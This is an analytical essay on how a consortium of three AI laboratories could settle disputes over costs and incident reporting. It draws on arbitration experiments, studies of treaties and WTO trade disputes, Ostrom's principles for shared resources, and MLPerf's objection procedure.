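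The dispute rate was 19 percentage points lower when players had to submit their final offers before the settlement offer than when they submitted them after it. A final offer can reveal something about the strength of a player's case, although a player with a weak case may bluff. Under the American Arbitration Association's standard rules, the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, which leaves time to negotiate. A consortium that adopts final-offer arbitration should probably keep that interval.

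### A suggestion before the ruling

A simpler change is to have a third party suggest a settlement before any binding ruling. Dickinson's *Alternative dispute resolution*, published by IZA World of Labor, reviews experiments, some of them his own, in which pairs received a recommendation they could reject. These pairs had fewer disputes than pairs that faced conventional arbitration without a recommendation. In a follow-up, the recommendation brought the two sides' final positions closer together even though the arbitrator ignored it.

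This result is hard to reconcile with Farber and Katz's advice to keep the parties uncertain about the ruling. In these experiments, giving both sides a common figure and correcting some of their optimism evidently mattered more than uncertainty. The recommendation worked best when the arbitrator either mostly followed it or mostly ignored it, and less well when the arbitrator gave it moderate weight. If A, B and C appoint a mediator, they should therefore decide in advance how much weight an arbitrator will give the mediator's figure.

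Laboratory subjects who have used arbitration once are more likely to use it again, which researchers call the narcotic effect. Arbitration also seems to slow learning. People who lose money in a failed negotiation become better at avoiding the next failure, and an arbitrator spares them some of that loss. The evidence for both effects is still sparse, but a consortium whose members dispute costs every year risks both, and could watch for them by checking whether the same members keep bringing back the same question.

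### Reading the same file from different sides

The optimistic bargainers in these experiments only had to guess a number. A and C also have to interpret a rule and a set of logs, which leaves more room for self-interest to influence their judgment. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer, 1995) tested how much a person's side in a dispute affects their reading of a file.

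*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment in which subjects received 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, where an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One subject in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. A judge who had read the same material had awarded $30,560, but the subjects did not know this. Each subject privately predicted the award, with a one-dollar bonus for coming within $5,000 of it, and stated what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each subject lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes that passed without agreement. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar.

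Half the pairs learned their sides before reading the file, and the rest learned them only after reading it and making their predictions. Among pairs that knew their sides from the start, the motorcyclist's prediction averaged about $18,500 more than the driver's, and 28 per cent failed to settle. Among the other pairs, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent failed to settle.

Both groups had the same facts, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. Personality can't explain it either, because the researchers decided who learned their side before reading the file. In earlier studies, stubborn people might have been both more biased and less willing to settle. People seem to find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased opinion they have already formed.

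The bias also appears in judgements of fair shares. In a 1979 experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis, subjects were told that one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work and had to name fair pay for another who had worked ten. Subjects assigned the role of the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, close to the $35.71 that equal hourly pay would give. Those assigned the role of the seven-hour worker said $30.29. A, B and C are in a similar position, since each side sincerely prefers the formula under which it pays less.

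In a 1954 study, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students from Princeton and Dartmouth a film of a rough football game between their universities and asked them to count the fouls. Each team's supporters counted fewer fouls by their own side than the opposing supporters did. In a dispute over rules, C's engineers could likewise see a contained test where A's see an attempted escape, without either group acting in bad faith.

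Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried to reduce the bias in a follow-up, *Creating Convergence*. The subjects were 98 business students in Chicago and Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grades. All of them knew their side from the start. Half also read that people in disputes often overlook the weak points of their own case, and then had to list theirs.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
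|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Gap between the two predictions of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Writing the list reduced the bias and increased the number of settlements. In earlier work, only telling people about the bias changed neither. Subjects expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

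If a list had the same proportional effect on A, B and C, it would shrink the gap between the payments they expect from a ruling from 0.7 to 0.15. They would then have a settlement range even if a ruling cost each side only 0.2. Without the list, the cost to each side would have to exceed 0.35. The effect might not be as large outside a classroom, but a consortium loses almost nothing by requiring each side to write such a list before it can call an arbitrator, and each side could keep its list private.

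One reason for caution is that some subjects may have taken the instruction as a hint to settle. Another is that the motorcyclist and the driver had no future dealings, while C has to consider how a settlement will affect its next failed escape. C could predict the ruling accurately and still refuse to settle, to avoid accepting a reading of "serious" that will bind it for years.

Experience alone probably does not remove the bias. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) discuss a field study of school boards and teachers' unions in Pennsylvania, which found biased views of fairness among people who negotiate contracts for a living. In their study of 468 students at twelve American law schools, Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier findings that lawyers and law students become overconfident when they represent a side.

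The 1995 experiment suggests another remedy, which is for members to form opinions before they know which side they will be on. When A, B and C sign their agreement, they could each classify twenty invented incidents as reportable or not, then discuss any they classify differently. The next failed escape might then resemble a case all three had already agreed on. Removing C's name from a real incident would help less, because C would recognise its own model.

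### Equal against unequal power

All these bargainers had roughly equal power. It is less clear whether equality itself helps people agree, and two well-known bodies of work support different answers.

The sociologists Edward Lawler and Samuel Bacharach developed a theory of deterrence in bargaining, which Lawler and his colleagues tested in the laboratory. Two people negotiated, each able to damage the other's interests, and the researchers varied how much damage each could do. Pairs who could do each other equally severe damage attacked less than pairs who could both do little, because each side feared retaliation. Unequal pairs attacked more often than equal ones, because the stronger side had less to fear and the weaker side had reason to expect an attack and to resist. The experiments did not support a rival theory, which predicted that a greater ability to do damage would tempt both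 sides to use it.

Jeffrey Rubin and William Zartman reviewed negotiations between strong and weak parties, many of them between states, and concluded that unequal parties often reached satisfactory agreements more efficiently than equals did. Equals tended to be preoccupied with protecting their status, and each waited for the other to concede. When power was unequal, the stronger party could take the lead, while the weaker one found allies or appealed to principles to improve its terms.

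The two findings are compatible because Lawler and his colleagues counted attacks, while Rubin and Zartman looked at how well the parties reached agreement. Two equals may never threaten each other and still fail to agree for years. The kinds of power also differ, since deterrence depends on the ability to do harm, whereas a large state may use its power to offer aid or access to its market. Reviews of completed negotiations can also leave out weak parties that never negotiated because they expected to lose.

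A, B and C can each harm the others considerably by leaving. The deterrence experiments suggest that they will rarely threaten to leave, and Rubin and Zartman's conclusion suggests that none of them will want to concede first. A mediator's suggestion should be most useful here, because both sides can accept a third party's figure without giving in to a rival. Members of a voluntary exchange of information have less power to hurt one another, so equality gives them less protection against hostile moves, such as using a rival's report in a sales pitch.

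### Groups that choose their own enforcement

A consortium has to choose its own procedure, whereas in the arbitration experiments the researchers chose it. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied this choice in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). People in groups of four could contribute money to a shared project. In one version, every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four, whether or not they had contributed, so each person earned more by keeping their money. Before contributing, each person could join an organisation that would penalise any member who gave less than the full amount. The organisation was formed only if everyone who had joined voted for it, and it had no power over those who stayed out.

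In a group of four, three joiners are enough to make the organisation worthwhile for them, because each gives up 1 and receives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The fourth person, who stays out, keeps 1 and also receives 1.2, for a total of 2.2. Joiners who care only about their own money should still vote for the organisation, because it leaves them 0.2 better off. In the experiment, joiners in this position often voted against it. Most of the organisations that groups did create included all four people, and those groups cooperated well.

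Fairness seems to have mattered more to the subjects than the extra 0.2. The same concern could stop members of an AI safety consortium from accepting costly duties while a leading laboratory remains outside, even if they would gain by accepting them. The unanimity rule made failure more likely in the experiment because one resentful joiner could block the organisation. Majority voting might create more organisations, but some of their members would have voted against forming them.

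In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) let groups vote for a formal penalty scheme, an informal one or no penalties. The formal scheme punished low contributions automatically but cost money to run. Under the informal scheme, members could fine one another at their own expense. Groups chose the informal scheme surprisingly often and used it successfully, and they were more likely to avoid the formal scheme when it was expensive. Informal penalties, and formal penalties too small to deter a selfish person, worked better in groups that had voted for them than in groups on which the researchers had imposed them.

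This supports letting the members of a small consortium vote on their procedure and starting with a cheap one. But the subjects could see exactly what everyone had contributed, so they could easily identify free riders. A and B can't see how many failed escapes C hasn't reported. Informal penalties would probably work better for unpaid fees, which every member can check, than for unreported incidents.

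## Studies of many agreements and disputes

Subjects in experiments use a procedure for an hour, but A, B and C would use theirs for years. Researchers have also studied large collections of treaties, contracts and trade disputes, in which governments and companies chose the procedure themselves and had much more to lose. This evidence is limited because nobody assigned the procedures at random. Parties choose a procedure to suit the problems they expect, and later decide which disputes to take to a ruling.

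### When parties provide for a third party

In *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions* (2007), the political scientist Koremenos examined a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had some provision on disputes, and the rest did not mention them. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her later book on 234 agreements, fewer than a third of environmental agreements had such a provision, while about twice that share of human rights agreements did. Some provisions only encourage friendly talks, so the share of agreements that commit states to a binding ruling must be lower than half.

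Agreements that dealt with one or more of three problems were more likely to have a provision. The first is uncertainty, for example about what the other parties are doing. The second is an incentive to defect, which exists when each party would gain by breaking the agreement even though all would lose if everyone broke it. The third is time inconsistency, when a party makes a promise sincerely but will later prefer to break it. The rule on serious incidents involves all three. A and B can't see C's logs, each laboratory gains by hiding its own incidents, and a laboratory that promises today to report everything may change its mind in the week before a launch.

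The second problem doesn't usually arise with technical standards. States may argue for a long time over which standard to adopt, but once they have chosen one, nobody gains by departing from it. Similarly, A, B and C could argue for months over a common file format for test results and then need no arbitrator to make them use it.

To guard against bias, the wider project described in *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) used two separate groups of researchers. One group judged which problems the parties to each agreement faced, and the other answered more than 500 questions about the agreement's design. A researcher who expected uncertainty to lead to arbitration clauses therefore could not bias both sides of the comparison.

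The pattern suggests that states know where they might need help, but it does not establish that the help works, because states could write provisions in the right places and then ignore them. An agreement without such provisions may still be useful, since Koremenos (2014) argues that enforcement can develop outside the text. Many international organisations have no explicit procedure for disputes, according to Allee and Elsig (2014), and others, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, rely mainly on mediation and conciliation.

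In *The Cost of Credibility*, Guzman explains why states often avoid mandatory dispute procedures. A procedure makes violations less likely by increasing the violator's losses, but when a violation happens anyway, the procedure leaves the parties jointly worse off. Suppose the consortium loses 5 from a hidden incident, and a ruling against the member that hid it takes 2 from that member in reputation and gives the others only 0.5. Each ruling then leaves the group 1.5 worse off. If the procedure lowers the chance of a hidden incident from 20 to 10 per cent, it prevents an average loss of 0.5 and causes one of 0.15. If it lowers the chance only to 18 per cent, it prevents an average loss of 0.1 and causes one of 0.27, so the members would be better off without it.

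A ruling about money causes the members a smaller combined loss, because whatever C has to pay goes to A and B. Members that hesitate to accept arbitration for everything could therefore start with cost disputes.

### How the wording of a contract affects a dispute

Lumineau and Malhotra (2011), in *Shadow of the contract*, studied what happens after a dispute starts. A law firm in Western Europe gave them its files on 102 disputes between companies and their suppliers. The files cover 1991 to 2005 and run to more than 150,000 pages. They checked each contract for eight kinds of clause. Two help the parties coordinate, by requiring regular written reports and prompt notice of any departure from the agreement. Most of the others control behaviour, for example through confidentiality, audits or provisions for lawsuits.

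The researchers then read all 2,293 messages in the disputes, counting a failure to reply as a message. They recorded whether each one argued about rights (who was correct under the contract or some other standard), interests (what each side needed), or both. In one case, a German company in the car industry accused a French software supplier of missing deadlines. The supplier suggested redefining the agreement, which is an appeal to interests. The German company ended the contract about two weeks later and went to court. The supplier's legal costs came to 14,720 euros on a contract worth 320,000 euros.

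Each additional kind of clause in a contract was associated with a rise of 5 percentage points in the share of messages about rights and 13 points in the share about interests. The researchers had expected the share about interests to fall. They suggest that companies learn about each other's needs while drafting a detailed contract. Coordination clauses strengthened the pattern. The share of messages about interests would be about 15 points higher for a contract with a fifth of its clauses devoted to coordination than for an equally detailed contract with none.

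Legal fees were higher in disputes where the parties argued more about rights, even after the researchers allowed for whether the case went to court. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages about rights was associated with fees about 16 per cent higher, and the same rise in messages about interests was associated with fees about 23 per cent lower. (These percentages assume that the published figures use base-10 logarithms, the base that fits the fees in the German case.) Part of the difference may have nothing to do with how the parties argued, because an easy dispute might produce both friendly messages and a small bill.

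About half the contracts had a clause on how to resolve disputes. Disputes under those contracts tended to cost less (a correlation of −0.38), but the contracts were also more detailed in general, so it is hard to say how much the clause itself contributed.

Messages about interests saved more money when the two companies differed more in power, as measured by revenue, so laboratories of similar size might save less than the average company did. This difference disappeared when the researchers measured power by how often each side mentioned having alternatives to the other. That measure is closer to an outside option than revenue is, but counting mentions is a crude way to estimate one.

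*Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict* (Malhotra and Lumineau, 2011) used data on 102 disputes between companies to study whether the companies kept working together. Clauses that control behaviour made companies more confident in each other's competence but less confident in each other's goodwill. On balance, these clauses made continued collaboration less likely, while clauses for coordination made it more likely. Continued collaboration matters more to a safety consortium than legal fees, because members need each other's candid reports after a dispute is over.

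The rules of an incident exchange look like coordination clauses, since they require reports and prompt notice. C may still experience them as control because its reports go to competitors. A, B and C could make the rules more like coordination by stating what recipients will do in return, such as checking their own models for the same fault and telling C what they find.

Lumineau and Oxley found that companies were more willing to resolve a dispute privately when they expected to do business again. A long relationship helped only if the companies had developed habits of cooperation. Otherwise, the longer they had dealt with each other, the more likely they were to end up in court. A consortium therefore can't count on disputes becoming easier to settle over time, particularly if its members have spent several years filing reports reluctantly.

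Each dispute in these studies was between only two companies, and both had already called their lawyers. The studies include no disputes that engineers settled over the telephone, and no one in B's position, with an interest in the rule but no part in the dispute.

### Trade disputes that end before a ruling

World trade provides a longer record of disputes. A government that believes another has broken a trade rule must first request consultations. If the talks fail, it can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to decide the case. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the losing government could block the panel's ruling. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Guzman and Simmons explain that its procedure removed this veto and was meant to shorten cases.

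In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Busch and Reinhardt (2000) studied disputes under both systems. About three-fifths ended before a panel ruled, most of them before the complaining government had even asked for a panel. Complainants were also most likely to get everything they wanted at this early stage. Since neither system could force a government to obey, the prospect of a ruling seems to have been more effective than the ruling itself. One plausible reason is that a government can avoid being publicly found in the wrong by conceding early, but loses that incentive once a panel has ruled against it.

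It would be a mistake to conclude that rulings do harm. Suppose that 60 of 100 disputes are easy and 40 are hard, and that a ruling always raises the chance that the defendant gives way by 10 percentage points. In easy disputes the chance rises from 80 to 90 per cent, and in hard ones from 20 to 30 per cent. Parties settle most of the easy disputes and take most of the hard ones to a ruling:

| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Defendant gives way |
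|---|---|---|---|
| Ended early | 50 | 10 | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Went to a ruling | 10 | 30 | 18 of 40 (45%) |

Rulings appear 25 points worse than early settlement, even though they helped in every kind of dispute. This selection problem affects any comparison between disputes that the parties settled and disputes that someone else decided for them. An AI consortium would face the same problem if it found that its members obeyed settlements more often than rulings and had to decide whether to keep its arbitrator.

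Trade disputes that reach litigation appear to differ from the rest. *Estimating a Model of Settlement Bargaining in the World Trade Organization* (2009) reports that disputes involving larger economies are more likely to be litigated. In a dispute between a large and a small country, litigation is more likely if the small country is the complainant. Lee and Wittgenstein (2017), in *Weak vs. Strong Ties*, found that a defendant's wider trade ties also help predict how its disputes settle.

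The 2009 paper assumes that governments can compensate each other only by changing their policies, since they do not normally pay cash. A, B and C can pay, so they should find it easier to settle than two governments that disagree as much. The early settlements in the trade record are therefore more encouraging for a cost dispute than they first appear. They are less relevant to a dispute over what "serious" means, because the members may then care more about the next case than about the payment in this one.

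An early settlement can also hurt members that take no part in it. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* compared trade flows, product by product, after all the WTO disputes between 1995 and 2011. When the two sides settled early and in private, the complaining country's trade gained more than that of other members. This advantage disappeared when a ruling had made the facts public. It was also much smaller when other countries had joined the dispute as third parties, although critics complain that third parties make settlement harder.

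A and C could treat B similarly. C might agree to give A a private briefing on the failed escape, and A might stop insisting on a full report. Both would be satisfied, but B would learn nothing, and the rule would remain unclear. The members could prevent this by requiring that everyone receive the terms of any settlement about a rule. C might then be less willing to offer A a generous settlement, but in a group of three the loss of secrecy would probably be small.

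### A court that one member could close

Governments that lost before a WTO panel could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court with seven members who served four-year terms. Appointing a member required a consensus of all WTO governments. The United States complained that the court was exceeding its powers and treating its earlier rulings as binding precedents, and in 2017 it began blocking all new appointments. In December 2019 the court fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended in November 2020, and the seats are still empty in 2026.

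WTO panels still rule on disputes, but a ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending. The appeals court has no judges, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing, and governments have done this with more than 20 panel reports. In practice, losing governments have regained the veto that the WTO had abolished, though the text on binding rulings has not changed.

A, B and C could make the same mistake if their agreement made rulings binding but required all three to approve each new arbitrator. C could then wait for a vacancy and refuse every name. A fallback like the ICC's, in which an institution makes the appointment, would prevent this. The American complaint also suggests that members may become less willing to accept an interpreter whose rulings bind them in later cases. They would be more comfortable if they could overrule an interpretation for future cases,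 for instance by a two-thirds vote. The WTO's rules let three-quarters of the members adopt their own interpretation of an agreement, but the members have never managed to use this power.

The European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and others responded in 2020 with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Governments that join agree in advance to send their appeals against one another to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. The award binds the parties without approval from the wider WTO membership. Japan joined in 2023 and Britain in 2025, which brought the total to 57 members, counting each EU country separately. The United States and India have not joined.

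By the middle of 2025 the arbitrators had issued only two awards, one about Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe and the other about Chinese court orders in patent disputes. The arrangement may still have affected other cases, since a government that cannot block a ruling by appealing to a court with no judges has more reason to settle or to accept the panel's report.

Unlike many subjects in the experiments on forming institutions, these governments bound themselves even though a major member stayed out. If C refused arbitration, A and B could likewise agree to arbitrate disputes between themselves and let C join later. This would help somewhat in the cost dispute, because A and B still have to divide their part of the bill, but it could not get them C's incident report.

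### Seventeen years of rulings and a truce

In October 2004 the United States complained to the WTO about European support for the aircraft maker Airbus, and the European Union complained about American support for Boeing. Panels and the Appellate Body spent years on the cases and found unlawful subsidies on both sides. Neither side fully complied. In 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to put extra tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 they allowed the EU to do the same to about $4 billion of American goods. Many of the tariffs fell on products such as wine, cheese and spirits, whose producers had nothing to do with aircraft.

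The United States and the European Union suspended their tariffs over aircraft subsidies for four months in March 2021, and in June they extended the suspension for five years. They also promised to finance new aircraft on market terms, set up a working group, and agreed to cooperate against unfair practices by other countries, with China in mind. In August 2025, while the United States was raising tariffs on most European goods, it agreed to charge only its ordinary rates on European aircraft and parts. The suspension was due to run until July 2026, so the 2021 agreement postponed the dispute over subsidies without settling it.

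The rulings may have contributed to the truce, even though the governments finally had to negotiate it. They had established that both sides had broken the rules, and the arbitrators had put a figure on the harm each had done. After 2020 each side could also hurt the other with tariffs, much like the equal pairs in the deterrence experiments, who rarely attacked. The negotiators might not have reached the same terms in 2005, when each government still expected to win. A new American president and a growing Chinese competitor also encouraged a settlement, and it is impossible to separate these causes using a single case.

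Three laboratories could not wait nearly this long. Even a year would be too slow for a ruling on the failed escape, because C might have replaced the model by then. The laboratories would also need to choose the type of penalty carefully. If A and B punished C by suspending their own incident reports, the people most at risk might be users of all three laboratories' models, who are in much the same position as the cheese makers.

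### Cheap procedures and fair burdens

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had kept shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems in good condition over long periods. In 1990 she proposed eight design principles that these lasting arrangements had in common. One was that users had quick access to cheap, local ways of resolving conflicts. Part of another was that what users took from the resource matched what they contributed.

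Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on later research. In 91 studies, they found 77 cases with enough detail to examine separately. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it met, leaving entries blank where the description was unclear. The table gives the success rates for five of the features.

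| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, cheap, local ways to resolve conflicts | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

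Low-cost conflict resolution was clearly associated with success, but eight of the 14 failed communities also had it. Whether benefits matched contributions distinguished successes from failures much better, although only 22 cases had the necessary information. In the Andean irrigation system of Huayncotas, all farmers help with maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate, and they consider this fair.

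These figures also have a selection problem. A community with few serious conflicts can resolve them easily by almost any method, and a researcher who knows a community succeeded may be quicker to notice its good institutions. Causation can also run in reverse. Cox and colleagues cite research on 95 community forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had begun to deteriorate.

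The principle on conflicts calls for cheap, local procedures, with no preference for agreements over rulings. Irrigation communities in New Mexico have long taken their conflicts with one another to outside courts, and they still share water on the basis of agreements reached in probate courts more than a century ago. At Chilika Lake in India, fishing communities and newcomers had no workable procedure for resolving conflicts when they began to compete in the 1990s. The conflict turned violent in 1999, when four people were shot, and the government's later attempt at mediation had not proved effective.

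A shared test facility resembles an irrigation system, because A can't use the hours that C uses. The evidence on contributions therefore supports basing payments on use rather than splitting them equally at 5 each. It doesn't show whether C should pay 7.5 or 9, since C pays the largest share under both formulas. Incident reports are different, because A can read one without using it up, so the main danger is free riding.

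The result on monitors is one of the strongest in the table, but it is harder to apply. Farmers in some irrigation systems water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking too much. A and B could watch C similarly at the joint facility, but they can't see C's own tests. They would need C's consent to send an inspector to those tests, and C would want to be sure that the inspector reported to its rivals only on safety.

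When water is plentiful, the New Mexican communities give each member a share in proportion to the land they own, which also determines how much work they owe. In a drought, the communities change the rule so that everyone gets enough to survive. A, B and C could similarly divide testing hours by payment in normal times and guarantee each laboratory a minimum when machines fail. A and B could then still test a model before release even if C had paid for most of the hours.

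## Rule disputes on record: MLPerf, BAPCo and W3C

MLPerf is a set of tests of how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the tests, lets every company that enters a round read its competitors' code and results before publication. Although MLPerf measures speed rather than safety, its entrants are rival chip makers and cloud companies with one vote each, and they have to decide together whether a result complies with the rules. A good result also helps to sell products, so A, B and C could easily have the same disputes over a shared evaluation.

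### How an objection proceeds in MLPerf

MLCommons publishes the procedure in its general rules for all MLPerf tests, and may have changed some details since the May 2024 version. The tests continue, and MLCommons (2026) released a new round of training results in June.

A review committee handles the objections. It consists of a representative of each company that entered the round, the chairs of the working groups that run the tests, and MLCommons' executive director and board president. Every entrant must review at least one other entrant's work. MLCommons ranks the entrants by number of results and pairs neighbours in the ranking, so companies that enter many results usually review each other.

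Suppose A, B and C have entered a round, and A finds that C's program skips part of a required calculation. A files an objection on GitHub, a website for sharing and discussing code. A must cite the lines of C's code and the section of the rules they break. If the dispute is about whether C's program does the same work as the official sample program, A must also cite the matching lines in the sample. The objection carries A's name, and B can add its own. If A decides it was wrong, it removes its name, and an objection with no names left at the deadline lapses.

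These requirements exclude vague complaints. If the agreement between A, B and C included them, A could not accuse C of hiding an incident without citing entries in C's logs and the words "serious incidents" in the agreement. This would quickly show that the two sides disagree about what that term means, not about the facts.

A and C should then discuss the objection and settle it if they can. The rules warn entrants not to "litigate details in an effort to disqualify competitors". If C accepts the objection, it marks the problem as one that needs fixing and repairs its code. Otherwise the committee takes over, on a schedule like this one:

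| Days after the submission deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 | Last day for filing objections |
| 10 | Entrants respond to objections |
| 11 | Committee decides easy cases and requests information on difficult ones |
| 13 | Committee decides the remaining cases |
| 18 | Committee settles all scores |
| 19 | Final code due, and last chance to withdraw a result |
| 26 | Publication |

The committee first looks for what the rules call "grudging consensus", which presumably means that members accept an outcome they do not much like. If it finds none, the entrants vote openly. Each organisation has at most one vote, and a company and its subsidiaries count as one organisation. A simple majority decides between two outcomes.

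When there are more than two options, the committee compares them in pairs. Suppose A, B and C voted this way on whether to publish a full report, a short note or no report on the failed escape. A would rank the options in that order and C in the reverse order, while B might put the short note first and no report second. If each could vote only for its favourite, every option would get one vote. In pairs, the short note wins because it beats both a full report and no report by two votes to one. If no option beats all the others, the one whose worst defeat is smallest wins.

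Committee members who have not entered results vote only to break a tie. The deciding vote goes first to the review chair, then to the chairs of the working group, and then, if the others have invited them, to the chairs of the group that measures power use. A chair whose own company has entered results cannot cast it. If nobody on the list is able and willing to vote, a random number generator decides, which prevents lobbying and avoids delay. All the entrants are waiting to publish on the same day, so a delay would probably harm them more than a wrong answer on one evenly balanced point.

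If C loses the vote, the committee gives it basic guidance on what repair would be acceptable. If A is not satisfied with the repair, the committee votes again at its final meeting. It can accept the repair, or ask C to withdraw the result or move it to the open division, where entrants do not have to match the official model. If C withdraws or moves the result, it loses a favourable comparison with its competitors, but it stays in the consortium and can enter the next round.

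### Why the accused company may vote

C can vote on the objection to its own result. MLCommons justifies this as a balance of interests, since C's competitors are on the committee too. A gains if C's result is removed, so when all three vote, A and C cancel each other out and B decides. If only C had to abstain, A would win with B's support and tie without it.

Excluding both A and C would leave the decision to B, which competes with both. In a group of rivals, a rule that barred members with a stake in the outcome from voting would exclude nearly everyone. MLPerf lets members with competing interests oppose each other openly. This probably also suits people who read the same file differently depending on their side, since nobody has to pretend to be neutral.

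But the interests may not balance. Suppose there are 20 entrants and C has the fastest system. If C's result is removed, the other 19 each move up a place, and C has only one vote. Their main reason to hold back is that the same people may judge their own code in a few months, possibly under the interpretation they have just adopted. A company that enters only once has less reason to hold back. The requirement to cite code and rules helps, because it is harder to vote for an objection that plainly misreads a line everyone can see.

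Open votes expose a company that votes against every rival, but they also let C remember who voted against it. The discussions and votes stay confidential within the round, so C's customers do not hear about an objection that failed. This lowers the risk of repeating the boiler case, in which a competitor's sales staff used a committee's interpretation to scare off customers. Some risk remains because rivals still decide what one another may publish.

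### Small faults and large departures

The committee may waive a correction if the faults together change performance by less than 2 per cent and do not affect the ranking. C would still have to correct the fault in its next submission. Suppose C's system trains a model in 100 minutes, and fixing the fault would add 1.5 minutes. If the nearest rival took 110 minutes, the committee could let the result stand. If the rival took 101, the fix would put C behind it, so the waiver would not apply.

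The waiver saves the committee from voting on faults that no customer would notice. An incident exchange could likewise skip votes on reports that arrive a day late or leave out a minor detail, as long as the omission does not affect what other members need to repair. The members would have to agree on how to measure such faults, which is easier for MLPerf because it already measures in minutes.

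The committee can depart from the rules, or exclude a submission that conflicts with MLPerf's purpose of producing "fair and useful" results, if two-thirds of the entrants, rounded up, vote for it. Entrants could use this vote to change a schedule that proved unworkable, or to exclude a submission that was deceptive but broke no particular rule. The rules are an incomplete contract, and the vote means that nobody has to predict every trick when writing them.

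The two-thirds threshold gives a minority more protection than a simple majority only if the group is large enough. With ten entrants, a simple majority is six votes and two-thirds is seven, but with three members both are two. A and B could therefore set the reporting rule aside over C's objection as easily as they could interpret it against C. To make setting a rule aside harder than interpreting it, a consortium of three would have to require a unanimous vote to set it aside.

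### The late submissions of 2022

The review committee's decisions set no precedents. If a decision reveals a gap in the rules, the working groups are supposed to fill it by changing the text. MLCommons gives no reason for the no-precedent clause in the rules, but it fits the rest of the procedure. The committee decides within days and in confidence, and MLCommons deletes the private files once the next round's submissions are public. So a newcomer could not look up what earlier entrants had decided, and would have had no vote on it. The clause also avoids the American complaint about the WTO's appeals court, that its rulings bound members in later cases without their consent.

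A dispute in 2022 tested the clause. Some companies missed the 5 August submission deadline for a round of tests on running trained models. They also missed the short grace period that the rules gave everyone, or did not know about it. The review committee voted on what to do, but how it voted is not public.

Afterwards, *Late submissions restricted to only extraordinary circumstances*, by working group member arjunsuresh, proposed a change to prevent another such vote. He wrote that most entrants had not known about the grace period. Fewer companies attended the working group meetings, where members made the rules, than the review meetings, where they applied them. He had followed the discussion himself but then looked for the rule in the wrong collection of documents.

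Dilip Sequeira of Nvidia had little sympathy for the late companies. A late submission in an earlier round had led to a very contentious review, and the working groups had adopted the current rule after debating the matter. The companies that were late this time had been members during that debate, so he thought the usual generosity to newcomers did not apply. He also thought that everyone had to be presumed to have read the rules.

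The proposer agreed in principle, but pointed out that "most people won't vote for a rule which they themselves are not aware of". This is a weakness of peer votes, because voters who have overlooked a rule themselves can easily see why somebody else did. An arbitrator would have applied the deadline whether or not the parties had read it. The claim that most entrants did not know the rule comes mainly from one person who wanted to change it, but it fits with another participant's remark that the last submission through the website had arrived shortly before 12.53 p.m. If the deadline was 1 p.m., as in MLCommons' sample schedule, nobody had used the grace period there.

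Members also worried about the next round. One participant cited the clause on precedents but doubted it would make a difference. The proposer asked whether it would be fair to hold a vote for one late company and refuse it to the next. The clause can stop a company from claiming that an earlier decision binds the committee, but the company can still ask for the same treatment, and members who have just excused one rival will find it awkward to refuse another. If A and B excused C's silence about the failed escape "without precedent", they should still expect members to cite that decision when one of them has an incident.

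Members in the thread responded by drafting a clearer rule while the case was fresh. Arjunsuresh first suggested extra time for packaging files, but other members objected that companies would use it to keep improving their results. He and Sequeira then drafted a narrower exception, which would accept a late submission only if a fault in MLCommons' own checking program had blocked it. The company would have to prove this and send the other entrants a digital fingerprint of its finished file, so that it could not keep changing the contents.

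The late-submission section of the 2024 rules does not include that exception. It allows a 60-minute grace period, "strictly enforced", and up to 72 hours for events such as blizzards or terrorism, if the committee approves. MLCommons promises to advertise the grace period as little as possible. This discourages companies from treating its end as the real deadline, but makes it more likely that some entrants will again be unaware of the grace period.

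### Objections after publication

Once a result is public, any MLCommons member, including one that did not take part in the round, can object by email if it believes that the result broke the rules and that correcting it would reduce performance by more than 5 per cent. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection. If they reject it, they explain why. Otherwise they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, who writes a confidential report of perhaps a page that includes the accused company's response. The chairs then answer the objector or investigate further.

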